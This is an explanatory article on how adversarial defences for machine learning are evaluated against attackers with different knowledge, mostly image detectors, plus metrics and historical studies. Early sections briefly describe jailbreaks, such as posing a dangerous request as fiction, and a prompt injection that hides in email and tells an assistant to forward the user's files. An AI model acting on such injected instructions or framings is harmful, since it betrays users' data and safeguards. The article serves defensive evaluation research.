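# Evaluating adversarial defences against attackers who do not know the defence and attackers who do

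## What a defence evaluation measures and what attackers it can assume

In machine learning security, a defence is a change to a model, or an addition to the system around it, that makes it harder for an attacker to get the model to misbehave. In a defence evaluation, testers check whether the defence works by attacking the defended system many times and counting how often they succeed. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, dates its first work to 2004, when researchers showed that a few careful changes to a spam email could get it past a linear filter while keeping it about as readable.

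Measuring ordinary accuracy requires little more than a sample of ordinary inputs. Evaluating a defence also requires an attacker, and the testers have to decide what this attacker wants, knows and can do. A defence may stop nearly every attack by people who have never heard of it but very few by people who have studied it, so readers need a description of the attacker to interpret a success rate.

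### Attacks and defences

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013, posted online in 2017) started with an image of a handwritten "3". They changed its grey levels step by step to lower the score a classifier used to tell 3s from 7s, until the classifier labelled the image "7". To a human, the result only weakly resembled a 7.

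Jailbreaks and prompt injections are attacks on language models. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak and the victim in a prompt injection. A jailbreaker might get a chatbot to give instructions for making a dangerous substance, which its developer trained it to refuse, by presenting the request as part of a novel. In a prompt injection, a user might ask an assistant to summarise the morning's email, which includes a stranger's message telling the assistant to forward the user's files to an outside address. The injection works if the assistant forwards them. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) includes concealment in the aim of a prompt injection, since a theft that the user notices at once is a weaker attack. According to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) in *The Attacker Moves Second*, jailbreaks mostly yield content that is dangerous to the public, while injections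 threaten a particular user's data and accounts.

A developer can harden a model, for example by training it on adversarial examples with their correct labels or, with a language model, by repeating the user's request after any untrusted text. Another option is to add a detector or filter, which leaves the model unchanged and flags suspected attacks so that the system can reject them. One detector examined in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) runs a classifier on an image and on coarser copies of it, and flags the image if the outputs differ too much. A hardened model has to give the right answer on an attacked input, while a detector only has to flag the attack without rejecting too many innocent inputs.

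A restriction outside the model limits what can happen if an attacker fools the model. Ordinary program code checks each action that an assistant proposes, such as sending an email or deleting a file, against a policy. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) names two systems of this type, CaMeL and Progent. This category overlaps with filters, since application code that inspects a model's reply before the user sees it could be classed as either. The position of the defence determines what the attacker has to beat in an evaluation, which may be a single network, a network and its detector at the same time, or a written policy.

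### The threat model

A threat model states the conditions under which a defence is supposed to hold. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing defences, divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The guide treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to refute.

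The PDF experiment of Biggio and colleagues shows the parts at work. Their target was a classifier that sorts PDF files into legitimate and malicious ones by counting keywords in the file's structure. Let $x^0$ be the keyword counts of a malicious file and $g(x)$ the classifier's score, which is positive for files it labels malicious. The attacker looks for a modified file $x$ that solves

$$\min_x\; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}, \quad x^0 \le x.$$

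The expression to be minimised represents the attacker's goal, which is to make a malicious file pass as legitimate, preferably by a wide margin. A file that only just passes would be caught if the threshold shifted slightly. The constraints represent the attacker's capabilities: the attacker can add at most $d_{\max}$ keywords and remove none, because adding an object to a PDF is easy but removing one tends to corrupt the file. The attacker's knowledge determines whether they can compute $g$ or must estimate it.

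For images, the usual constraint is a bound $\epsilon$ on the distance between the original and the altered picture, for instance that no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$. A defence must withstand attacks within the bound, and only those attacks count against it. Carlini and colleagues say that if a defence is claimed to hold up to a distance of 1.5 on some measure, an attack that goes beyond 1.5 may be interesting but has not broken the defence.

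Capabilities also include how many queries and how much computing time and human effort the attacker can use. Carlini and colleagues see few reasonable threat models in which an attacker could run 100 steps of search but not 1,000, though testers are tempted to set the limit low because search takes so much computation. Nasr and colleagues go further and give their attacker a large amount of computing power throughout, because they want to know whether a defence holds, not how much effort it takes to break. They accept that a defence may legitimately rest on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but a defence that a cluster of commodity processors can break in a day does not offer that level of difficulty.

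### Knowing the model and knowing the defence

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) studied ten detectors of adversarial images and defined three attackers by what each knows. Here, $F$ denotes the classifier and $D$ the detector that protects it.

The zero-knowledge attacker builds adversarial examples on $F$ without knowing that $D$ exists. To simulate this attacker, a tester runs a strong attack on $F$ alone and then checks how many of the resulting examples $D$ catches. The perfect-knowledge attacker has $D$'s parameters, so the tester minimises a single loss function that is low only when $F$ gives the wrong label and $D$ raises no alarm. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and training method, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data. This attacker uses a transfer attack, which means training a substitute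 detector on other data, attacking it, and hoping that the resulting examples also work on the real system.

The more familiar terms "white-box" and "black-box" usually describe what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has the parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a small change in each part of the input. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, which may include the model's numerical scores or only the final text or label. Whether the attacker knows of the defence is a separate question, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) treats it as one when classifying attacks. *AuxBlocks* (Yu, Yu and Li, 2019) presents the two questions together in a table. The table below extends that one and includes an attacker from *Breaking the Assumptions*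 (2026), a test of jailbreak defences, who can query the model but does not know which defence is in place.

| | Unaware of the defence | Knows the defence, but not its parameters or settings | Knows the defence and its parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Has the model's parameters** | Zero-knowledge attacker of Carlini and Wagner; "static adversary" of He and colleagues | Limited-knowledge attacker, where classifier and detector are separate networks | Perfect-knowledge attacker; "adaptive adversary" of He and colleagues |
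| **Lacks the model's parameters** | Attacker in *Breaking the Assumptions*, who tries jailbreaks already in public circulation | Defence-aware attacker in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* | Someone with the full source code of a filter who can only query the model behind it |

In the upper left cell, the attacker has every parameter of the model and can compute exact gradients, but does not know the defence. Researchers who test against this attacker can truthfully report a white-box attack, but a reader who takes "white-box" to cover the whole system will wrongly think the attacker also knew the defence. The opposite corner has no settled name, although it describes a common situation in which the attacker has read everything about a filter but has no access to the weights of the commercial model it protects.

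Papers use labels for attacker knowledge inconsistently. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (Alam, Datta and colleagues, 2022) calls its zero-knowledge attacker "black-box", even though that attacker generates its adversarial examples on the unsecured model. In *MINE* (2026), a proposed defence against prompt injection, the "grey-box" attacker knows the system's architecture but not the defence's settings, while the "adaptive" attacker knows the full algorithm and every setting. It is therefore safe to rely only on a paper's description of what the attacker was given, not on the label.

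### Where the levels of knowledge come from

The 2013 evasion paper by Biggio and colleagues does not contain the zero-knowledge threat model that later papers attribute to it. Carlini and Wagner introduce their three attackers with the words "As done in Biggio et al.", Carlini and colleagues credit the 2013 paper with the zero-knowledge model, and Alam and colleagues cite both that paper and Carlini and Wagner. Biggio and colleagues define only two scenarios, perfect knowledge and limited knowledge, and both concern knowledge of the classifier. With perfect knowledge, the attacker has the feature space, the type of classifier and the trained model. With limited knowledge, the attacker has the feature space and the type of classifier, and collects a separate data set from a similar source to train a surrogate, or stand-in, for the target.

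An attacker who is ignorant of the defence was unnecessary in the paper because a malware classifier is itself the defence, and anyone who sets out to evade it knows that it is there. The two questions in the table are therefore the same in this case. They differ only when someone adds a detector to a model that has another task, as in the systems that Carlini and Wagner tested.

The two scenarios come from a broader framework that three members of the same group had set out in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2013, posted online in 2017). It specifies an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability and derives the best attack from these. Biggio and Roli later used the term "zero-knowledge" for a different attacker, a black-box one who starts with almost no information about the model and learns by querying it. They were uneasy about the name because somebody attacking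 an image classifier already knows what task it performs and that its inputs are pixels.

In the 2013 experiment, attackers had to get malicious files past classifiers that wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate files. Attackers with perfect knowledge could evade a linear classifier almost every time by adding 5 to 10 keywords. Those with limited knowledge, using a surrogate trained on only 100 files, did only slightly worse. Neural networks at first looked much more robust, because their scores were nearly flat far from the decision boundary and the attack, which followed the gradient, stalled after a few steps. The attack succeeded far more often once it included a term that drew the search towards the region where legitimate files lie. So even a perfect-knowledge attack can overstate security if it searches badly. Later researchers found the same problem in defences that make gradients useless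 to an attacker without removing the inputs that fool the model, and they named it gradient masking.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

The word "adaptive" has two common uses, and a test can be adaptive in either sense without being adaptive in the other. Carlini and colleagues call an attack adaptive if someone designed it around the details of a particular defence after the defence's designers had finalised it. The attacker asks why existing attacks would fail against that defence and changes them accordingly, perhaps by using a different loss function.

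The attacker in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts during the attack. It is a system built on a language model that writes an injection, examines the defended system's response, and revises its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Such an attacker does not need to be told anything about the defence. Conversely, a person who has studied a filter may write one message to get past it and send it once, with no feedback. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), which tests the robustness of language models used to grade text, treats knowledge of the defence and adaptation to feedback as separate limitations. It covers neither attackers who know the filtering rules nor attackers who adjust later turns of a conversation to earlier replies.

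In practice, the two senses of "adaptive" overlap. A defended system's replies carry information about its defence, and an attacker who tries thousands of variants ends up keeping those that pass it, knowingly or not. Nasr and colleagues combine both senses by choosing the method they think most likely to defeat each defence, then running it in a loop that uses the result of each attempt to adjust the next. But He and colleagues, Lan and colleagues and *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* all define the adaptive attacker by awareness of the defence, so it is safer to read "adaptive" on its own as meaning designed around the defence. Adjustment from one query to the next is better described explicitly.

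### What a defender may keep secret

The standard reason for assuming that an attacker knows the defence, even though a real one may not, is Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should remain secure when everything about its design is public. The principle comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military ciphers. Cryptographers publish their algorithms and keep only the keys secret. Carlini and colleagues argue that, in machine learning, the principle means nobody should count on hiding the defence algorithm, even where the model is available only through queries. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) likewise argues that assuming uninformed attackers may raise the measured level of security, but that the increase depends on secrets that may be impractical to keep.

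The principle still allows the defender to keep a key secret. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can easily replace the secret, using an efficient procedure to generate a new one after a leak, and that an attacker who queries the system cannot extract any information about it. Random numbers that the system draws afresh for each input meet both conditions, provided the attacker is allowed to know their distribution. A fixed random vector that the system adds to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

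Trained parameters are a harder case, and testing against a limited-knowledge attacker in effect tests whether keeping them secret protects the defence. The PDF experiment is discouraging. Its surrogates learned from the target's own answers on 100 files, but results were similar with the files' true labels, which an attacker can use without querying the target. Retraining the target would have changed the secret parameters but left most of the weakness, since anyone with similar data can build a similar classifier. These were small classifiers with about 100 features, so the numbers should not be assumed to hold for large networks. Still, a defence that relies on hidden weights needs evidence that an attacker cannot succeed by training a substitute.

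### What the testers count

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempted cases in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. The goal must be defined first because it determines which cases count as successes. For an injection, *MINE* counts the queries on which the model outputs what the attacker wanted. For speaker recognition, Lan and colleagues distinguish attacks that must make the system identify the speaker as one chosen person from attacks that succeed if it identifies anyone except the true speaker. The same recordings can have a much lower ASR under the stricter goal.

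Robust accuracy looks at the same events from the defender's side: it is the share of inputs that the system still handles correctly when each is attacked within the threat model. With a set of attacks $\mathcal{A}$ and $n$ test inputs $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, it is

$$\mathrm{RA}(\mathcal{A}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i)) = y_i\big],$$

where $a(x_i)$ is what attack $a$ makes of the input, $f$ is the defended system, and the bracket is worth 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For a system with a detector, rejecting an attacked input also counts as correct. The minimum sits inside the sum, so an input survives only if every attack in the set fails on it. Suppose one attack fools the first 50 of 100 inputs and another fools the other 50. Accuracy is 50% against either alone and 0% against the pair. Since no test includes every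 possible attack, the figure is an upper bound on the true robustness, and adding an attack can lower it but never raise it.

Robust accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) need not add up to 100%. If a classifier is right on 90 of 100 clean images and stays right on 45 of them under attack, its robust accuracy is 45%. He et al. attack only images that the classifier got right to begin with, so their ASR would be 45 out of 90, or 50%. A tester who counts every error under attack would report 55%.

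Neither measure is enough for a detector, because a detector that rejects everything stops every attack. The evaluation also has to report the false positive rate, the share of innocent inputs that the detector flags. Carlini and Wagner point out that a detector with 60% accuracy may be very useful or worthless, depending on whether its errors are missed attacks or false alarms. They suggest reporting at least the share of attacks caught when 1% of natural inputs are flagged. The speaker recognition survey uses "false positive" differently, to mean a stranger whom the system accepts as the original speaker, so a false positive there is a successful attack rather than a false alarm.

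## What each kind of result can and cannot prove

A robust accuracy of 99% against a zero-knowledge attacker supports a much weaker claim than the same figure against an attacker who has studied the defence, because the second attacker can tailor attacks to that defence.

### Why failing the weak test is decisive

An attacker who knows the defence can always ignore that knowledge. Whatever a zero-knowledge attacker can send to the system, a perfect-knowledge attacker can send too, as long as both have the same goal, the same limits on changing the input and the same budget. Let $\mathcal{A}_0$ be the set of attacks open to the zero-knowledge attacker and $\mathcal{A}_1$ the set open to the perfect-knowledge attacker. Every attack in $\mathcal{A}_0$ is also in $\mathcal{A}_1$. Since extra attacks can never raise robust accuracy,

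$$\mathrm{RA}(\mathcal{A}_1) \le \mathrm{RA}(\mathcal{A}_0).$$

The limited-knowledge attacker falls somewhere between the two.

Suppose zero-knowledge attacks fool a defended classifier on 70 of 100 images. A perfect-knowledge attacker could submit the same 70 altered images, so robust accuracy against that attacker is at most 30%. If the designers claimed 80%, this result proves them wrong without an adaptive attack. But if the zero-knowledge attacks fool the classifier on only one image, robust accuracy against a perfect-knowledge attacker could be anywhere from 0% to 99%.

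The inequality compares attackers who differ only in knowledge, and threat models usually assume that the informed attacker has that knowledge from the start. An attacker who had to use half of a fixed query budget to identify the defence would have fewer queries left for the attack, and could do worse than one who used the whole budget on standard attacks.

A defence can also easily pass the weak test without making a system any safer. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, compares this to a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which anyone can decrypt by shifting the letters back. Changing the shift to 14 defeats the only known attack, but the new cipher is just as weak. Gradient masking can have the same effect on image classifiers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), researchers got around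 seven of nine defences accepted at one leading conference, using attacks designed for defences that obstruct gradients.

Carlini adds that defending against existing attacks was already a solved problem by 2018. Of the more than 200 defence papers then online, well over half presented a defence that worked against attackers limited to existing methods. He also warns against comparing a new defence's score of 90% against fixed attacks with an older defence's score of 10% against adaptive ones. The older defence may score lower only because somebody tried harder to break it.

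### What an attack can show and what needs a proof

Testers can run only some of the adaptive attacks in $\mathcal{A}_1$. If $T$ is the set they ran, then $\mathrm{RA}(\mathcal{A}_1) \le \mathrm{RA}(T)$, so the measured accuracy is again only an upper bound. An adaptive attack that lowers a claimed 60% to 5% refutes the claim. If accuracy stays at 60%, the testers know only that the attacks they ran failed to lower it. This is still much stronger evidence than a pass against a zero-knowledge attacker, because the testers were looking for the defence's weak points, but its strength depends on how well they looked.

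Carlini and colleagues describe robustness as a negative goal, since the designer has to show that no attack works. Ordinary testing is poorly suited to showing this. They give the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, while an attacker who searches for one may find it quickly.

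Only a proof can give a lower bound. For some models it is possible to certify an input, which means proving that no altered version within a distance $\epsilon$ of it changes the model's answer. It makes no difference what the attacker knows, because there is nothing within that distance to find. If $C$ is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that carry such a certificate, then

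$$C \le \mathrm{RA}(\mathcal{A}_1) \le \mathrm{RA}(T).$$

If a proof establishes robustness on 40 of 100 images and an adaptive attack succeeds on 45 of the others, the true robust accuracy lies between 40% and 55%, with 15 images undecided. A better attack would lower the upper bound, and a better proof would raise the lower one.

Carlini and colleagues prefer provable approaches where they are available, but in 2019 these mostly worked only on networks designed to be verified. Verifying an arbitrary network often required too much computation, even at modest sizes, and the estimated robustness of the best unproven defences was orders of magnitude greater than any certified robustness. A certificate also covers only the inputs that have been checked, so it gives no guarantee for the next image a user uploads.

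Certification can also reduce accuracy. *ATHENA* (Meng, Su and colleagues, 2020) compared its own defence with randomised smoothing, a certifiable method that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. On a set of small photographs in 100 classes, randomised smoothing's error rate stayed between 56.82% and 65.36% across all the attacks and strengths tested. But on clean and weakly attacked images, it made more mistakes than the undefended network.

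### When an adaptive attack does worse than a zero-knowledge one

An informed attacker can do everything an uninformed one can, so an adaptive attack that succeeds less often than a zero-knowledge attack is badly built. Suppose a paper reports 62% robust accuracy against a zero-knowledge attack and 75% against an adaptive one. Robust accuracy against informed attackers is then at most 62%, not 75%, and it is lower if the adaptive attack fooled any images that the zero-knowledge attack missed. These results do not show that knowing the defence hurts the attacker.

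When a black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, Carlini and colleagues recommend finding the inputs on which only the black-box attack succeeded and working out why the white-box attack failed on them. Gradient masking is a common cause. It hinders white-box attacks that use the defended model's gradients, but a black-box attack built on a substitute model never uses those gradients.

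If an adaptive attack does worse than a zero-knowledge attack, testers should check that both had the same budget and inputs, and that the gap is larger than chance would produce, before blaming the adaptive attack. They can also prevent this result by adding the zero-knowledge attacks to the adaptive set.

### Whether to report the zero-knowledge result

The researchers discussed here do not dispute the inequality, but they disagree about whether a zero-knowledge result belongs in a paper at all. Carlini and colleagues write that "there is no justification to study" an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and that surviving one is a bare minimum that gives no evidence about later attacks. They add that the 2017 study of ten detectors, by Carlini and Wagner, included the zero-knowledge attacker only to show that some detectors failed even against such a weak opponent. Carlini and Wagner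 now regret not making this explicit, and they discourage others from citing the study in support of the zero-knowledge threat model.

Meng and colleagues draw a different lesson from the same guide. Citing Carlini and colleagues, they test the zero-knowledge attacker first because a defence that fails there will also fail against adaptive attackers. This is a sound argument for using the test as a screening step, and the 2017 study used it in a similar way. The attacks are available off the shelf, so a designer can discard a bad idea in an afternoon. But the argument only justifies running the test, and a pass is weak evidence that the defence will withstand adaptive attackers.

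*ATHENA* also shows how hard it is to compare results across levels of knowledge. The defence combines the outputs of several classifiers, each trained on images altered in a different way, such as by rotation or compression. The zero-knowledge attacker has access only to the undefended network. Against one such attack, averaging the outputs of 22 classifiers gave an error rate of 34.64%, compared with 50.4% for a single network trained on adversarial examples.

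The perfect-knowledge attacker makes small changes to an image, one after another, until enough of the 22 classifiers are wrong. Only 7.4% of the altered images fooled a majority vote when Meng and colleagues kept the total change small, but 71.8% did when they allowed a change about five times as large. They note that these stronger examples were visibly distorted and took 34 seconds each to make, 170 times as long as a zero-knowledge example. The distortion is a fair objection if the threat model requires subtle changes, but the time is a weak one because half a minute of computing would deter few attackers who have a reason to attack.

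These figures do not isolate the effect of knowledge, because the allowed distortion, the attack method and the way of combining the classifiers also varied, and the ensemble had only 12 classifiers in the black-box tests. Another experiment comes closer by varying the share of the 22 classifiers that the attacker knew, from 20% to 40%, 60%, 80% and all of them. The attack succeeded more often as the attacker knew more classifiers, even though the changes to the images did not get larger.

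The defence also included a separate detector, which caught 89.8% of the perfect-knowledge attacker's examples on handwritten digits. The attack was designed to fool the classifiers but not the detector, so this was a zero-knowledge test of the detector, even though it is listed under white-box attacks.

The second reason for reporting both results is to measure how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. If a defence has 90% robust accuracy against zero-knowledge attacks and 20% against adaptive ones, most of its apparent protection depends on the attacker's ignorance. However, both figures are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, so the gap between them can be wrong in either direction. A poor zero-knowledge attack makes it too large, and a poor adaptive attack makes it too small. A paper can therefore seem to show that secrecy hardly matters only because little effort went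 into its adaptive attack.

### The argument from real attackers

The third reason is that many real attackers are unsophisticated. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known case for taking such attackers seriously. The team, which included researchers from universities and companies such as Meta and Norton, searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found only two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

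In July 2022, a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords, could not confidently classify 9,174 pages imitating the most targeted sites. Two researchers went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). Fraudsters have used such methods against text-recognition software for decades.

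It is very difficult to tell from a page whether its maker computed gradients or guessed well, and Apruzzese and colleagues say that the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker. In a February 2023 talk on the paper, they answered the question in their title with "We cannot prove it (yet)". A further problem is that the sample came from pages on which the detector was uncertain, so an attack good enough to get a page confidently classified as legitimate would never have reached the analysts.

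Their evidence also shows more about the attackers' methods than about what the attackers know. Someone who blurs a logo so that software cannot read it presumably suspects that software is checking the page. In another of their case studies, a Facebook spammer knows that a machine learning system is in place and changes the content or their own behaviour to avoid it. Facebook's system has four layers, and a blocked spammer usually cannot tell which one caught them. These attackers lack the model's parameters, and probably much else, but they know there is something to evade, so they are much closer to the limited-knowledge attacker than to the zero-knowledge one.

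Simple attacks can also be adaptive. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2020 contest in which one group of entrants built malware detectors and another tried to get 50 malicious programs past them. The best detector stopped 77% of the malware submitted in the attack round and included a layer designed for attackers who learn by querying. The winning attackers got all of their samples past every detector, mainly by hiding each malicious program inside another program. They needed no gradients, but they did have to pay attention to how the detectors behaved to notice that this method defeated most of the models' ability to detect anything.

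*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a later paper on network intrusion detection, uses the realism argument to conclude that most defences against gradient-based attacks bring little benefit for the effort they take. It cites the lack of evidence that real intruders use gradients. The original evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, since a lack of recorded cases is weak evidence when nobody can recognise a case. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the realism argument by pointing out that attackers can search without gradients: they can try random changes to a file, keep the best one and repeat. On this view, gradients mainly make the search more efficient, so a model that is weak against a gradient attack may also be weak against a patient attacker who doesn't use gradients.

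Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners about how they use AI for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, and compared the answers with the threat models of the six most studied attacks. They found that every threat model applied to some real systems, but that researchers often gave the attacker more access than is common in practice.

Apruzzese and colleagues printed an exchange with an anonymous reviewer in their appendix. The reviewer accepted defences that hold against attackers who can only query a system, but objected to defences that work only because the attacker does not know what the defender is doing. Apruzzese and colleagues agreed that it would be better if every defence held against attackers with perfect knowledge, but complained that reviewers reject papers for assuming anything less, even where the weaker attacker is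 more likely.

The reviewer's distinction seems right, and it gives little reason to assume a zero-knowledge attacker. A defender can often limit access, for instance by capping queries, but has much less control over whether people find out that a defence exists.

Researchers agree more about whether to deploy a defence. According to *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), the need for a robust model depends on how likely and how frequent attacks are, and on how much accuracy the model gives up. Carlini and colleagues accept that where attacks are very unlikely and mistakes do little harm, any loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs may be too much. A company can reasonably decide on these grounds to do without a defence, but they do not make a zero-knowledge result evidence that a defence is robust.

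### A mixture of attackers

An invented example shows how far the realism argument can go. Suppose that 5% of attempts against a system use adaptive attacks, which succeed 95% of the time, and the other 95% come from zero-knowledge attackers, who succeed 1% of the time. The overall attack success rate is

$$0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.95 \times 0.01 = 0.057,$$

or 5.7%. Someone who saw only the adaptive result would expect almost every attack to succeed, and would be badly wrong about the system's present situation. Someone who saw only the zero-knowledge result would expect 1%, and would be wrong by a factor of nearly six. Out of 10,000 attempts, 570 succeed, and 475 of those are adaptive. So even on the realist's own terms, the adaptive success rate is the more important of the two measurements.

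The calculation also depends on the assumption that 5% of attempts are adaptive. If $p$ is the share of adaptive attempts, the overall rate is $0.01 + 0.94p$, which is 19.8% when a fifth of attempts are adaptive and 48% when half are. For several reasons, $p$ is likely to change once the defence is in use.

A defence changes which attacks work, so the mix of attackers observed before it was introduced is a poor guide to the mix afterwards. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers weigh the effort and expense of an attack against its benefits and choose the least demanding method that works. If so, today's attackers use simple tricks partly because those tricks succeed. A defence that cuts their success rate to 1% removes that reason, and attackers who still want what the system protects will look for something better.

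Attackers also copy each other. One person may study the defence and publish an attack that gets past it, and anyone can then use that attack without knowing why it works or even that there is a defence. Suppose a tenth of the zero-knowledge attempts in the example switch to a copied attack with a 95% success rate. The overall success rate rises from 5.7% to 14.6%, though only one person has learned anything about the defence. A single adaptive attacker who automates their attempts can have a similar effect, because $p$ is a share of attempts, not people.

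A 2021 contest is one example of attackers responding to one another. Entrants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors with as few queries as possible, and a public leaderboard showed everyone's progress. Apruzzese and colleagues reconstructed the timeline. By day 12, one entrant had got every page past every detector, using 608 queries. The others then knew that it was possible and what score they had to beat. A second team did it with 343 queries on day 41, and the eventual winners did it with 320 on day 42. The winners said that seeing the leader's score had made them drop a plan to copy the detectors, which takes many queries.

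Apruzzese and colleagues doubt parts of the winners' account, but think neither later result would have been likely without the first. The leaderboard showed only scores and query counts, not details of the attacks. Contestants competing for a prize may respond to each other more than criminals do, so the contest is better evidence that attackers can adjust this way than of how often they will.

The mix can also change in the defender's favour. If half of the zero-knowledge attackers in the original example go elsewhere, 5,250 attempts remain, and about 523 of them succeed. The attack success rate rises from 5.7% to about 10%, but fewer attacks succeed than before. A defender who wants to predict harm therefore needs to estimate the number of attempts as well as the mix, and a laboratory test of the defence cannot provide either estimate.

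## Image detectors tested under three levels of attacker knowledge

To measure how much an attacker gains from knowing a defence, testers have to keep the defence the same while changing the attacker's knowledge. Carlini and Wagner did this in 2017 with ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose detecting adversarial images, and they bypassed all ten. The detectors are now mainly of historical interest, but the study is still a good model for paired testing because it uses the same attack algorithm at every level of knowledge.

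### Ten detectors, tested in a fixed order

Three of the detectors use a neural network to tell natural images from adversarial ones. Another three use principal component analysis (PCA), which expresses each image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, ordered by how much their weights vary across the data set. Two more apply other statistical tests. The last two try to change the label the network gives an adversarial image, one by repeating the classification with random changes to the network and the other by blurring the image first.

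Carlini and Wagner used two data sets, MNIST (70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (60,000 small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). Their undefended networks classified 99.4% of the digits and 91.5% of the photographs correctly. They had to rebuild seven of the detectors because the code was unavailable, so the results for those seven depend on how faithful the copies were. In several cases they first confirmed that the copy caught the older, simpler attacks.

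They ran the zero-knowledge test first, then the perfect-knowledge test. They considered the limited-knowledge test worth running only if the first attack failed and the second succeeded. Otherwise, they inferred that a limited-knowledge attack would succeed if the zero-knowledge attack had, or fail if the perfect-knowledge attack had. The second inference holds only if the perfect-knowledge attack was a good one.

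Some detectors failed even the zero-knowledge test. One PCA detector examined values inside the network in several stages and rejected an image if any stage rejected it. Its designers reported that the first stage caught 80% of attacks with no false alarms. Against Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack on MNIST, the first stage caught 62% while flagging 37% of natural images, and the complete detector flagged 92% of natural images. One statistical test, which compared a whole batch of images with natural ones, could not distinguish 100 adversarial digits from natural digits.

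Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse in the zero-knowledge test than people had believed. The attacker knew nothing about the detector in either the earlier tests or this one, so the poor results came from a stronger attack rather than more knowledge. An experiment on the effect of knowledge therefore has to keep both the defence and the attack's strength fixed.

### The search for an adversarial image

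The attacker starts with an image $x$, chooses a wrong label $t$, and looks for a nearby image $x'$ that the classifier labels $t$. Before a classifier produces probabilities, it computes a raw score for each class, known as a logit. With $Z(x)_i$ as the logit for class $i$, the attack uses gradient descent to minimise

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

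The first term measures the size of the change as the sum of the squared pixel changes. The loss $\ell$ is positive while some other class scores higher than $t$. Once $t$ outscores every other class by $\kappa$, the loss stops falling and the search can work on making the change smaller. Setting $\kappa$ to zero gives an image that the classifier only just mislabels. A larger $\kappa$ gives a more confident mistake, which requires a bigger change but is more likely to carry over to another model.

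The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too small, the search barely alters the image and the label stays correct, while too large a value makes the search alter the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner find $c$ by binary search, but a good value exists only if the loss responds to changes in the image at a fairly steady rate.

The attack uses logits instead of probabilities because the logit difference changes at the same rate throughout the search. Suppose a classifier has two classes and the target's logit is 20 below the other's. The target's probability is about two in a billion, and a small change in the logits barely moves it. When the two logits are equal, the same change moves the probability about a hundred million times as far. With probabilities, a value of $c$ large enough to start the search would therefore make the classification term far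 outweigh the distance term by the end.

The attack looks for the smallest change that works, with no upper limit, so it almost always succeeds. Its success rate therefore means little without the mean distance from the original image. A defence is useful to the extent that it makes the attacker change the image more than an undefended network requires.

### One detector at all three levels

Kathrin Grosse and four co-authors proposed one of the neural-network detectors in 2017. Their method adds an extra class to the classifier, so a network for the ten digits gets an eleventh label meaning "adversarial". The designer trains an ordinary network, makes an adversarial version of every training image, gives these versions the eleventh label, and trains a new network on the original and adversarial images.

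For the zero-knowledge test on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner trained this detector on images from their own attack. They then ran the attack on the ordinary network, using test images, and gave the resulting images to the defended network. It flagged 98.5% of them and classified half of the rest correctly, so fewer than one attack in 100 worked. The detector had an advantage because it had been trained on images from the same attack.

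For the perfect-knowledge test, they ran the algorithm directly on the defended network, and it succeeded every time. The mean distance was 2.26, 10% more than the 2.05 for an undefended network. Both tests used the same algorithm and detector, but the attacker now followed the gradients of the defended network. The detector had apparently learned to recognise the images that fool the undefended network, but it still missed others almost as close to the originals.

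For the limited-knowledge test, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half and trained a defended network on each half. The attacker had full access to one network and used it to make adversarial images to fool the other. This attack succeeded 98% of the time, at a mean distance of 5.3. Between two undefended networks, it also succeeded 98% of the time, at a distance of 5.1.

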